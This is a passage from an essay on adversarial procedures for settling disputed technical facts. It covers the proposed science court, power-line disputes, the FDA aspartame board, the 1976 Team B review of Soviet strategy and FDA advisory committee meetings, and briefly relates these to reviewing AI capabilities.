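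Mazur also tried it in a dispute over a high-voltage transmission line planned for upstate New York. Citizens' groups were fighting the line in the mid-1970s, partly because they feared its electric and magnetic fields would make people ill. At the state's permit hearings, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, argued that the fields might be hazardous, and other experts argued they were not. Mazur wrote to Becker, Marino and four of the experts on the other side, offering to act as referee. The results appear in Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*.

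Becker and Marino first sent Mazur three claims: that these fields *can* cause biological effects in people, that the fields from high-voltage lines are *likely* to do so, and that no such effect can be shown to be harmless. The opposing experts objected that the claims were untestable because "biological effects" covers an enormous range of changes, "likely" comes with no criterion, and refuting the first or third claim would require proving that something does not exist.

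In their second attempt, Becker and Marino specified a particular design of 765-kilovolt line and an exposure as short as five years. They claimed that exposed people would be more likely to differ from a comparison group in growth, signs of stress, nervous and circulatory function, and behavior. They gave examples of measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A researcher could refute the claims by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to call false. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge, and asked for a complete list of measurements so that Becker and Marino could not name new ones if the first set showed nothing.

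The exchange also removed one disagreement. Becker and Marino had believed that one of their opponents considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not hold that view. The two sides had opposed each other in the controversy for about three years without comparing their positions point by point.

This was one small trial, conducted by letter, and the referee later wrote it up with the experts from one side. Even so, it is good evidence that hostile experts can state a factual dispute separately from the policy dispute. Whether the line affects blood pressure was clearly a separate question from whether to build it.

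But the trial doesn't answer Casper's point about who chooses the questions, since Mazur had decided in advance to examine the dispute about health. Setting the burden of proof also involves values. Mazur and his coauthors give the example of an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year does some kind of harm. No judge could reject this without evidence on every possible disease, so an honest report would leave the claim open, and readers might worry about apple juice. Statistical tests raise a similar problem. Under the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. If the figure in a study of radiation and cancer is 6 percent, the judges would report no significant effect, although the result plainly suggests an effect.

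Whether to treat a 6 percent result as a warning is a policy question, because it depends on which mistake would be worse. Kantrowitz could answer that the judges should publish the figure and let officials decide how to interpret it. That seems right, but it means the judges' one-line finding, which most people will read, is the part of the report most likely to contain a hidden value judgment.

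### Advocacy, cost and undue authority

Other critics accepted that facts could be isolated but objected to deciding them through adversary procedure. The law professor Abraham Sofaer called such procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding scientific truth, because it is designed to give the parties a fair hearing rather than to get the right answer. Advocates try to win, and trials are slow and expensive. Field recalls that the federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts lasted over ten years and filled more than 7,700 pages of transcript.

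Kantrowitz did not expect advocates to be objective. He thought scientists with strong opinions would keep advising governments under any procedure, and he wanted their opponents to question them before someone neutral. This answers the complaint about bias fairly well, because the alternative is often a committee that includes the same advocates but lacks the questioning. It is less convincing about the judges. Richard Talbott, another critic, pointed out that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably formed a firm view of it. Taking judges from a neighboring field, as the task force proposed, reduces that problem, but those judges have somewhat less expertise.

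Some evidence on how scientists behave in these roles comes from a 1977 review of fusion reactor designs. That spring, the federal energy agency had to choose among eleven unconventional designs, and officials thought ordinary peer review would take too long. A *Physics Today* news item that ran alongside *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) described the procedure they used instead. Advocates, who had usually helped develop the design, defended it while critics looked for its weak points. A panel of physicists, reactor specialists and a representative of the electric utilities then scored each design on its physics, the technology it would need, and how desirable the finished reactor would be.

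James Decker, who chaired the organizing committee, was generally pleased. He reported that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that critics sometimes came to support a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. But he complained that some of the critics did not fully understand their role or did not take it as seriously as others did. These critics seem to have had little to gain from doing the job well. Sofaer's fear of excessive advocacy did not come true here, even though the advocates had research money at stake. A dispute with angry residents and large investments might bring out worse behavior in both advocates and critics.

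The most heated objection was that the verdict would carry too much authority. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan a serious attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Critics at Leesburg asked how a little-known researcher could challenge the findings of a supreme court of science, and others worried that funders would drop anyone on the losing side. Nelkin thought readers would take the findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications.

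Kantrowitz (1977) answered part of this in *Science Court Experiment*, an article for trial lawyers. He wrote that any finding would stand only until new evidence arose and that the court would make no recommendations about public action. These rules are sensible, and they answer the comparisons with Galileo's trial. They do less to address Nelkin's worry, because the court would have no control over how a newspaper or a government department summarized its report. The FDA's aspartame board, the nearest thing to a science court in practice, had the opposite problem, because the FDA overruled it within a year.

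### Mazur's version without judges

By 1993 Mazur had concluded that the judges were probably unnecessary. He based this on the New York exchange and a few informal hearings that Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth about the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, New York, and the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defense system. In each case the opposing experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had supposed. Nobody could settle the remaining disagreements at the time, usually because suitable data did not exist. Mazur reasoned that a panel of judges would therefore keep reporting that the question was unanswerable with current knowledge, and that no panel was needed to reach that conclusion. He wanted to keep the referee, who would help the two sides write one list of the facts they agree on and a shorter list of those they dispute.

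This version is much cheaper and largely removes the objection about authority. But Field argues that people defending the status quo usually bargain only when they might lose, so a procedure that cannot rule against them may not get them to negotiate, and a third party who can declare the evidence inadequate may be essential. Field's argument seems stronger where a company or an agency claims that a danger has been ruled out. In the reactor hearing, for example, it would have mattered a great deal if a neutral party had found that nobody knew how well the emergency cooling would work.

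Mazur's experience supports Field. After he improved the list of claims about the New York line, the experts who thought the line safe declined to continue. One called an adversary approach "anti-science", and another said that a hearing might lend Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. A third warned that a science court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and disturb the nation's power transmission system. Mazur and colleagues comment that there is little reason to enter a debate that is more likely to help the other side. In every trial, Mazur found that the side losing the policy fight wanted the hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded to take part.

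### The Minnesota power line

In 1973 two electric cooperatives announced a 172-mile, direct-current transmission line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies refused to let it follow the interstate highways because it would be unsightly. State agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the cooperatives planned a route diagonally across many farmers' fields. In an interview archived by the Chicago radio station WFMT, the political scientist Paul Wellstone said that a young farmer named Jim Nelson learned by accident in June 1974 that the line would cross his land. The protests that followed led to destruction of property and some violence.

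After Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, his staff sorted the farmers' complaints into three groups: compensation, whether the cooperatives had followed the law in choosing the route, and health and safety. The staff thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. For the third, Perpich publicly proposed a science court in March 1977. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it, and a mediator began talks between the two sides.

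The cooperatives agreed with the governor that the court should consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider much more:

- whether anyone needed the line
- whether it could take another route
- the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes
- the effect of the line on farming

They also wanted the governor to be the judge, in place of a panel of scientists. Some protesters saw a use for the idea. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a special edition of their newsletter from December 1977 that carried articles in favor of a science court evaluation and a halt to construction. In the spring of 1978 Perpich rejected both of the farmers' conditions, and the court never sat.

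Casper and Wellstone interviewed farmers in the protest and concluded that health had never been its main cause. The farmers objected to giving up land without their consent for a public need they doubted. Casper and Wellstone thought health got so much attention partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, steered protesters toward it, and partly because an uncertain health threat helps recruit supporters. The governor's assistant Ronnie Brooks disagreed and said that health and safety were by far the main issues the farmers had raised. Casper was not neutral. He had attacked the science court in print in 1976, and he ran for lieutenant governor in the 1978 primary on a platform built around the power line. He and his running mate took 20 percent of the vote against Perpich. But the farmers' list of demands supports his account, since most of it has nothing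 to do with health.

Kantrowitz replied that a broader public forum would be fine, as long as a science court handled only the scientific part of it. This could have worked in principle, but the farmers had good reason to refuse a hearing on health alone. It would most likely have found that nobody had demonstrated any harm, and officials would probably have taken this as permission to finish the line without a hearing on whether it was needed. It also made sense for the farmers to ask for the governor as judge, because whether the state needs a power line enough to take farmland for it is a political decision, and voters can remove a governor.

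The case therefore supports Casper's objection in a form that the New York trial could not test. Both sides could have written testable claims about blood pressure, but they could not agree that the dispute was about blood pressure. Supporters of the science court blamed the timing, because the dispute was far advanced when Perpich stepped in. Banks (1980) reviews the case in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* and reaches a similar conclusion. Banks thinks a science court can no longer resolve a dispute once it has reached the general public, and would keep the procedure for narrow regulatory questions on which scientists themselves disagree.

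Kantrowitz offered another explanation to Physics Today. The energy agency could order the fusion scientists to take part, but the governor could not order the farmers or the cooperatives to do so. He also counted one success that needed no hearing. In early 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer, and he reported that the possibility of one was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines.

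### The aspartame board

A regulator that decides whether a product may be sold has more leverage than a governor, because the manufacturer cannot withdraw from the hearing and still get approval. The FDA once used that leverage in a way that closely resembled Kantrowitz's plan.

The product was aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by the drug company G. D. Searle. The FDA first approved it in 1974, relying on the company's animal studies. The brain researcher John Olney and the consumer lawyer James Turner objected. In 1975, before aspartame went on general sale, the agency suspended its approval because investigators had found problems with how Searle conducted and reported its research. Outside pathologists then re-examined the main studies. The FDA put the remaining scientific dispute to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of independent scientists that the agency could convene in place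 of a trial-type hearing.

The FDA's rules let the parties nominate candidates for the board, and the commissioner made the appointments. He chose Walle Nauta, a brain anatomist at MIT; Vernon Young, a nutrition scientist there; and Peter Lampert, a specialist in diseased brain tissue at the University of California, San Diego. The board's two main questions were whether aspartame, alone or together with the flavoring glutamate, could damage the brain and whether aspartame could cause brain tumors.

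The board heard the case in early 1980. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993), which compares four American regulatory disputes, reports that numerous scientists with different views of aspartame testified before the three judges, and that scientists, not lawyers, asked all the questions. Some observers called it a science court, while others thought it was closer to a seminar because nobody argued for a particular policy. Unlike the judges in Kantrowitz's plan, Nauta and Lampert worked on the organ in dispute. This helped them follow the evidence but also made it easier to accuse them of having prior opinions. Critics complained of possible disciplinary and institutional bias on the panel.

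The board found that aspartame was unlikely to damage the brain at the amounts people would consume. But it concluded that the rat studies did not rule out the possibility that aspartame caused tumors, and that Searle should do more testing before the sweetener went on sale. Lawyers criticized the written decision because it did not cite the hearing record, as a court's decision would, and because its legal weight was unclear.

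The board's findings were only advice, and in July 1981 the new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, approved aspartame for use at the table and in certain dry foods. Hayes accepted the board's view on brain damage but rejected its view on tumors, because he held that the existing studies showed with reasonable certainty that aspartame did not cause brain tumors in rats. He also cited a Japanese rat study that the board had not had. Jasanoff writes that the agency went ahead without waiting for additional evidence. That is true of the further testing the board had asked for, but because of the Japanese study, Hayes and the board were not judging quite the same record.

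Part of this dispute was factual, such as how to read the rat studies. But whether "more testing is needed" also depends on how sure a regulator should be before people start eating something, and the three scientists had no more authority than Hayes on that question. Under the task force's rules, they should have reported only what the studies established and how much doubt remained. Hayes could then have approved the sweetener without appearing to overrule his own experts on the science, or he would have had to say openly that he accepted the remaining doubt.

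Later official reviews have mostly supported the approval. In July 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", citing limited evidence on liver cancer. That category reflects the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not the risk at normal doses. At the same time, a joint World Health Organization and Food and Agriculture Organization expert committee on food additives left its acceptable daily intake unchanged at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. The FDA disagreed with the classification and continued to regard the approved uses as safe. These reviews do not show that the board was wrong to ask for more tests in 1980, when much of the later evidence did not exist.

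Jasanoff credits the board with pinpointing where the scientists disagreed, but doubts that it much improved the FDA's assessment. She concludes from her four cases that regulators do better when outside scientists negotiate with the agency and the other parties than when they act as judges. Her best example is the FDA's review of sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe and occasionally fatal reactions in some people with asthma. An expert panel drafted a report in favor of warning labels, then held a public meeting with consumer groups, scientists and the food industry. The discussion persuaded the panel that labels were not enough, and it recommended banning sulfites on some foods, notably fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously opposed the ban.

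Jasanoff judges success largely by whether the parties accept the result. Acceptance matters to an agency that needs its rules to last, but people can also agree on something false, and when industry supplies the evidence, one of the negotiating parties has produced the data. Her example of a failed confrontation is the dispute over Alar, a chemical for regulating plant growth. In the 1980s a scientific panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency rejected the animal studies the agency had used to link Alar to cancer. The agency put off a ban and asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new tests, which apparently confirmed the danger. Jasanoff blames the adversarial relationship between the panel and the agency. The panel's demand for stronger evidence before the agency acted probably contributed as much to the delay, and a friendlier panel with the same standard of proof would have caused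 it too.

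## Team B and the 1976 estimate of Soviet strategy

In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave three panels of outsiders its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and let them write rival assessments. The exercise became known as Team B, a name people now use for any review in which a second team works from the same secret evidence as the official analysts. The intelligence agencies, like a manufacturer, controlled the evidence behind their own conclusions. Unlike the reactor hearing and the aspartame board, the exercise had no one to judge between the two sides.

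### The yearly estimate and the complaint against it

A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question. In the 1970s, the director of central intelligence sent these estimates to the president. One, numbered 11-3/8, appeared every year and covered Soviet forces for intercontinental war over roughly the next ten years. CIA officers led the drafting, the State Department and the armed services took part, and an agency that disagreed could add a dissent.

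Critics said the estimates had understated the size and threat of the Soviet buildup. They were right about the number of missiles in the 1960s. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. Garthoff was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later took part in the arms limitation talks with Moscow. In October 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, and the real number was 1,371. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had already chosen to build more than 1,000.

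By 1974 the argument was more about what the Soviet Union wanted its missiles for than about how many it had, since satellites could count them. In that year's estimate, the CIA's drafters doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly decided whether to accept equality with the United States or seek clear superiority. The armed services dissented, saying that Soviet leaders expected a decisive shift in their favor.

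### How the advisory board obtained the exercise

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent people including the physicist Edward Teller, reviewed intelligence work for the president. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) how the board won approval for a "competitive analysis" of the Soviet threat. The board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed the analysis in a letter to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, replied with the unanimous support of the heads of the intelligence agencies that the board should first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

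The board already believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. According to Garthoff, some of its members were also helping to organize what became the Committee on the Present Danger, which wanted the United States to give up the arms talks and détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. Board members then took an active part in choosing the outside experts who would investigate their complaint.

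### Three panels and twelve weeks

Two of the panels examined technical questions. One assessed how accurately Soviet missiles could hit their targets, which determined whether a surprise attack could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. The other assessed whether Soviet air defenses could stop low-flying bombers. The third panel assessed what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for, and "Team B" usually means this panel alone.

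Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the objectives panel. His associates were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. The five advisers included Paul Nitze, a former official; Paul Wolfowitz of the government's arms control agency; and a serving Air Force general, so the group came from outside the intelligence estimate but not entirely from outside government. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the selectors deliberately chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

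The members had security clearances, and the CIA set up a library of classified documents for them. They had twelve weeks, and most offered one to three days a week. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records their first meeting, on August 18. Pipes observed that the advisory board had given them no fixed mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. The participants agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their timetable called for an outline on September 8, briefings from outside experts a week later and a draft by September 24.

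People who have studied a subject for decades will have opinions about it, and Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming later denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. Even so, the planned order of work left the experts little room to change anyone's mind. A lawyer's brief can be one-sided because the other side files its own and a judge reads both, but the finished report described itself as a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". The opposing document was the estimate itself, which covered far more ground and which the agencies had started before the panels existed. After the first drafts, the two sides met formally three times, and then the estimators decided which criticisms to accept.

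### How the objectives panel inferred intent

The panel began by observing, correctly, that American intelligence relied mainly on satellites and listening devices, which reveal weapons but not the reasons for building them. Analysts have to assume some purpose to interpret the weapons, and if they never state that assumption, they tend to base it on their own country's thinking. The panel called this "mirror-imaging". Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide and of nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and the panel argued that the estimators had taken for granted that Soviet leaders thought the same.

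The panel's remedy was to study Soviet history, institutions and military writing. It held that leaders of an authoritarian state cannot tell their own officials one thing and mean another, because officials treat such statements as instructions. Under Soviet doctrine, war was an instrument of policy, and a country could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel compared this doctrine with what the Soviet Union was building. American intelligence had found more than 700 sites hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for the high command and major headquarters. The panel concluded that the whole buildup exceeded what deterrence required, and that Soviet leaders were therefore seeking superiority. It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to mount direct military challenges to vital Western interests.

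Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging was a real fault. For years the estimators could not understand why Moscow built so many medium-range bombers and missiles, because Americans cared most about weapons that could reach the United States. Soviet planners also had to consider NATO forces in Europe and, later, a hostile China. Garthoff says critics of mirror-imaging missed this example, but the panel made much the same complaint about how the estimates treated these forces.

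The panel had much weaker grounds for inferring the purpose of the forces from their size. A country may build more than deterrence seems to require because it is afraid, has several enemies or wants to match its rival. Garthoff points out that the United States had built even larger strategic forces while describing its goal as deterrence. A Soviet analyst using the panel's method would have concluded that Washington was preparing to win a nuclear war.

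The panel also read the evidence in a way that made its theory very hard to refute. It took Soviet leaders at their word when they spoke of victory to their own officials, but treated their statements to Westerners that nuclear war would be mutual suicide as attempts to influence foreign opinion. It saw Soviet risk-taking abroad as a sign of growing confidence, and if the Soviets backed down, it assumed they were waiting until they were stronger. Each reading is plausible alone, but together they leave almost nothing that a Soviet leader could have said or done to count against the panel's conclusion.

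### Bombers, submarines and budgets

Team B also made specific claims that later evidence could test, including several about the Backfire, a new medium-sized Soviet bomber. The agencies disagreed about whether it was meant for targets near the Soviet Union or in the United States. A CIA analysis put its unrefueled radius of action at roughly 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, while most of the intelligence community thought it was about 2,800. Team B replied that the unrefueled figure mattered less because the planes had refueling equipment. The panel acknowledged the evidence for a regional role: the Soviet Union had no sizable tanker fleet, crews had practiced refueling very little, and most observed flights were short. But it noted that a smaller aircraft, the Fencer, could already reach most important NATO targets. It expected the Soviet Union to produce perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984,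 and argued that there would then be too many Fencers and Backfires for regional missions alone.

This argument depended on the panel's production forecast. Garthoff gives the actual figure for 1984 as 235, so much of the predicted surplus never appeared. The Soviet air force trained Backfire crews and deployed the bombers for use in the regions around the Soviet Union, as the CIA had expected, and Garthoff says the panel considerably overestimated the aircraft's range. The panel had criticized the estimators for neglecting Soviet concerns in Europe and Asia, but it gave those concerns too little weight in its own analysis of the Backfire.

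The second claim was about American missile submarines, which depended on staying hidden in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of learning to find and track them within ten years. The panel pointed to a large Soviet research program on detecting submarines without using sound, for instance from magnetic disturbances or the wake. American intelligence had seen no working system of this kind. The panel wrote that, after so much investment, the absence of one "is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some such systems.

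The heavy spending was a reason to take the possibility of a system seriously, but the failure to see one was not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in three chance that a system exists, and an even chance that American intelligence would have noticed it. If nobody has noticed one, the chance that it exists falls to one in five. The chance falls by less if the system would be very well hidden, but it cannot rise. An unsuccessful research program would explain both the spending and the lack of results, and that seems to be what happened, since Garthoff reports that the threat never arose.

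The panel's better argument for looking again was that American specialists understood some of the technologies poorly and that the Navy closely controlled much of the relevant evidence. The panel said its own reasoning could be worked out without access to the intelligence gathered since 1974. It also sensibly asked for a full review by scientists with no stake in the answer. But it accused the estimators of putting the chance of Soviet success at zero, when they had written that there was "little potential" for it.

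A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the agencies accepted that they had been underestimating Soviet military spending by that much for a decade or more. Building on this finding, the panel claimed that the needs of the civilian economy had not limited Soviet strategic forces at all and were unlikely to in the foreseeable future. According to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and they did not speed it up again for nine years. The CIA was also late to notice the change. The official figure for growth from 1976 onward was 4 to 5 percent a year until 1982, when the agency's own analysts found an average of about 2 percent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases.

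The panel made similar mistakes about missiles and civil defense. It worried that the Soviet Union could turn its mobile, medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental SS-16s by adding a third stage. The Soviet Union never converted any SS-20s or deployed the SS-16. The panel also thought Moscow would probably reach its goal of holding losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level, citing a Soviet manual that put losses at 5 to 8 percent of the urban population. In later estimates that remain untested, the CIA calculated that an attack would immediately kill about 85 million Soviet people if they had little or no warning, and 15 million even if the government had evacuated the cities and filled the shelters.

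### What the narrower questions changed

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the two technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise. Both panels made a constructive contribution, and there was "mutual give-and-take" between them and the official analysts. The committee found little of this on the broader questions about Soviet objectives.

CIA notes of a joint meeting on September 9 give some idea of how the technical panels worked. Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, said that the newest Soviet missiles looked designed for high accuracy, but that nobody could determine their accuracy from the design alone because it depended on the guidance instruments. There was no data on the guidance in two of the most important missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, but his panel still believed the instruments were better than the estimate allowed. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake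 then argued that American bombers would have great difficulty getting through Soviet air defenses. Drake thought the defenses could probably cut the attacking force to 10 or 15 percent of its original size. But he also mentioned some evidence against his side's view, which was that Soviet exercises put less emphasis on defense against low-flying aircraft than the panel would have expected.

Narrowing the question to missile accuracy did not guarantee a correct answer. The official estimates of Soviet accuracy had indeed been too low in the early 1970s, but the estimators raised them too far after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected. Garthoff says that Team B had also overestimated the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19. In 1978 the agencies predicted that American missiles in silos would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. They discovered the mistake in 1983 and later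 moved the date to the early 1990s.

The narrow question did provide a number that both sides could argue about and later evidence could correct, but there was nothing comparable for Soviet objectives. Garthoff writes that intelligence could never have settled whether Soviet leaders believed superiority was within reach, and that even now nobody can fully settle it, although no evidence has appeared that they did. An AI capability finding is closer to Herbst's question than to Pipes's, as long as the reviewers assess what a model can do and not what its developer or a future attacker will want.

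The comparison does not isolate the effect of scope, because the objectives panel's members were also chosen for their opinions, several of them were famous, and its subject divided Washington politically. A balanced panel might have done better with the same broad question. But it would still have lacked evidence that could settle the matter, and members' prior beliefs probably count for more when such evidence is missing.

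### The Senate committee's findings

The committee studied the original documents, interviewed people from both sides and the advisory board, and rechecked the record after some Team B members commented on its draft. It examined only the procedure and declined to say who was right about the Soviet Union.

It thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and wanted more of it. It also credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical intelligence. It objected mainly that the objectives panel represented only one segment of opinion, so the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Supervision of the panel was fairly loose.

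The committee also criticized the intelligence agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. It said the agencies had let others portray them as "doves" (people inclined to play down the threat), when their analysts held a wide range of views. According to Senator Gary Hart of Colorado, the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

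Accounts of the exercise also leaked to the press several times, although Bush and Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as the board's chairman, had both told the participants to keep it secret. A *New York Times* article of December 26, 1976, included the claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee found false. The committee could not establish who had leaked the information, and it said the press accounts were garbled and one-sided.

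The objectives panel had foreseen part of this problem. On December 2 Pipes told the members that a CIA official had refused to declassify their report. They considered publishing the parts that contained no secrets, or writing articles on the same subject. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and that others would use them to discredit it. Because the report stayed secret, newspaper readers could not compare the leaked version with what the panel had written.

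The committee recommended that future outside reviews use broadly representative groups and that the officials who commission the reviews supervise them more strictly. It also wanted the estimates to state disagreements openly, with the assumptions and evidence behind each view.

### The defense and the critics

Three senators added separate views. Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent and argued that a team with known opinions and a position to advocate had discouraged more balanced judgments.

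Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York replied that the one-sided membership was reasonable because the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. He compared it to a hypothetical 1962 team of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. His argument answers the complaint that the panel had opinions, since a challenger without any would be of little use, but it does not explain why there was only one challenger or why nobody judged the result.

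Wallop went further and wanted separate, competing teams that would each make the best case the evidence allowed. He also reasonably objected that the committee could not assess the quality of the estimates without asking whether they were accurate. The committee could hardly have judged their accuracy in 1978, though later historians could.

In December 1976 Pipes and his colleagues recommended a new outside team roughly every second year, with different members each time, to "play the adversary role". They admitted that outsiders would bring their own biases, but thought outsiders would be free of the pressures inside the intelligence agencies. Under their proposal, other agencies could criticize the team's report after it had gone to the president, but could not revise it. In 1981 Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff and asked what the CIA had done with the 1976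 report. Garthoff describes this as a personal interest that the administration did not pursue.

The title of Anne Cahn's history, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998), places the exercise in the political campaign against détente. Garthoff, who calls her book excellent, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. This verdict seems about right for the forecasts, but it is too harsh on the criticisms of method, since the panel was right to complain about mirror-imaging, the old budget figures and the neglect of medium-range forces.

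The official record was not good either, and its errors changed direction over time. These examples come from Garthoff's account:

| Date of estimate | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| October 1964 | 400–700 launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 launchers by mid-1976 | 1,601 | Too low |
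| October 1972 | A new heavy bomber in service in 1978 | It arrived in 1988, in very small numbers | Too early |

The critics of the mid-1970s were reacting mainly to the low forecasts of the 1960s, but every yearly estimate from 1974 through 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. Garthoff suspects that the estimators were partly overcompensating for earlier mistakes, at least on missile accuracy. He thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, though it encouraged the hard-liners in Air Force intelligence and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious.

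Team B was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimates indicated. Such an assignment encourages worst-case conclusions, and the estimators were already erring in that direction. Garthoff writes that "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'" was needed in 1976, but nobody had asked a panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming.

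## FDA advisory committees and their conflict-of-interest rules

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices and other products. Unlike Team B's objectives panel, they meet in public, consider similar questions repeatedly, and hear evidence from both the company and the agency's own reviewers. Because they have met for decades, researchers can count how often the agency follows their advice and check whether members with a financial stake vote differently.

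### A drug meeting from start to finish

The FDA does not have to consult a committee about a drug, and usually doesn't. It calls a meeting mainly for important new types of medicine or for hard decisions, such as those about drugs that are in great demand but may do little good, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

The agency also chooses who sits on the committee. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes the two committees that review opioids. Each has 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, and may have a non-voting industry representative. Standing members serve up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting.

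A meeting on July 29, 2026 illustrates the rest of the procedure. Capricor Therapeutics, a company in San Diego, wanted approval for deramiocel, a treatment made from donor heart cells. It was meant for patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, mostly in boys, and often kills through heart failure. The FDA had rejected deramiocel a year earlier, and the company had returned with results from a new trial called HOPE-3. BioSpace's *FDA advisers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy in chaotic adcomm* reports most of what happened:

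1. The company and the FDA's reviewers each write a briefing document about the evidence. Two days before this meeting, the reviewers' document argued that HOPE-3 had found no statistically significant difference between deramiocel and a placebo after 12 months.
2. The company presents its case. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, told the committee that parts of the FDA's document were hard to reconcile with what had actually occurred.
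3. The FDA's reviewers present their own analysis.
4. Members of the public speak. Here, families described living with the disease.
5. The committee questions both sides and discusses the evidence. All of this is public, apart from closed sessions for trade secrets.
6. The members vote on a question that the FDA has written, and explain their votes. Three members thought there was substantial evidence that deramiocel worked for Duchenne heart disease, and nine did not.
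7. The FDA makes its decision, which need not follow the vote.

The company and the reviewers disagreed about how to analyze one trial. A statistical analysis plan specifies which comparisons will count, so that a company cannot pick the most flattering one after seeing the results. *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Capricor argued deramiocel had succeeded under a revised plan, while the reviewers said the findings did not hold up under the analyses specified beforehand. Marbán complained that the reviewers had relied on a draft plan that was never meant to be part of the application. Several members thought the result depended too much on the choice of method, and the trial specialist Janet Turk Wittes called it "very fragile".

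In Kantrowitz's science court, a referee would have tried to settle which plan applied before the hearing began. An FDA meeting has no such step, so the members had to judge both the paperwork and the medicine in the same vote.

The wording of the question also mattered. Capricor Therapeutics (2026) objected that it covered a narrower use than the company had proposed and left out whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The committee had been more favorable about the drug's effect on arm function, but the FDA asked members only to discuss that effect, not to vote on it. Capricor had an interest in criticizing the question, but Cynthia Tifft, a member who voted no, was also frustrated with the phrasing. Heffernan reports that the FDA refused to approve deramiocel on November 20, but the source is weak because *KXCO's Model Books Are Three for Three on FDA Decisions* promotes a stock-picking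 service.

### Where the procedure is adversarial

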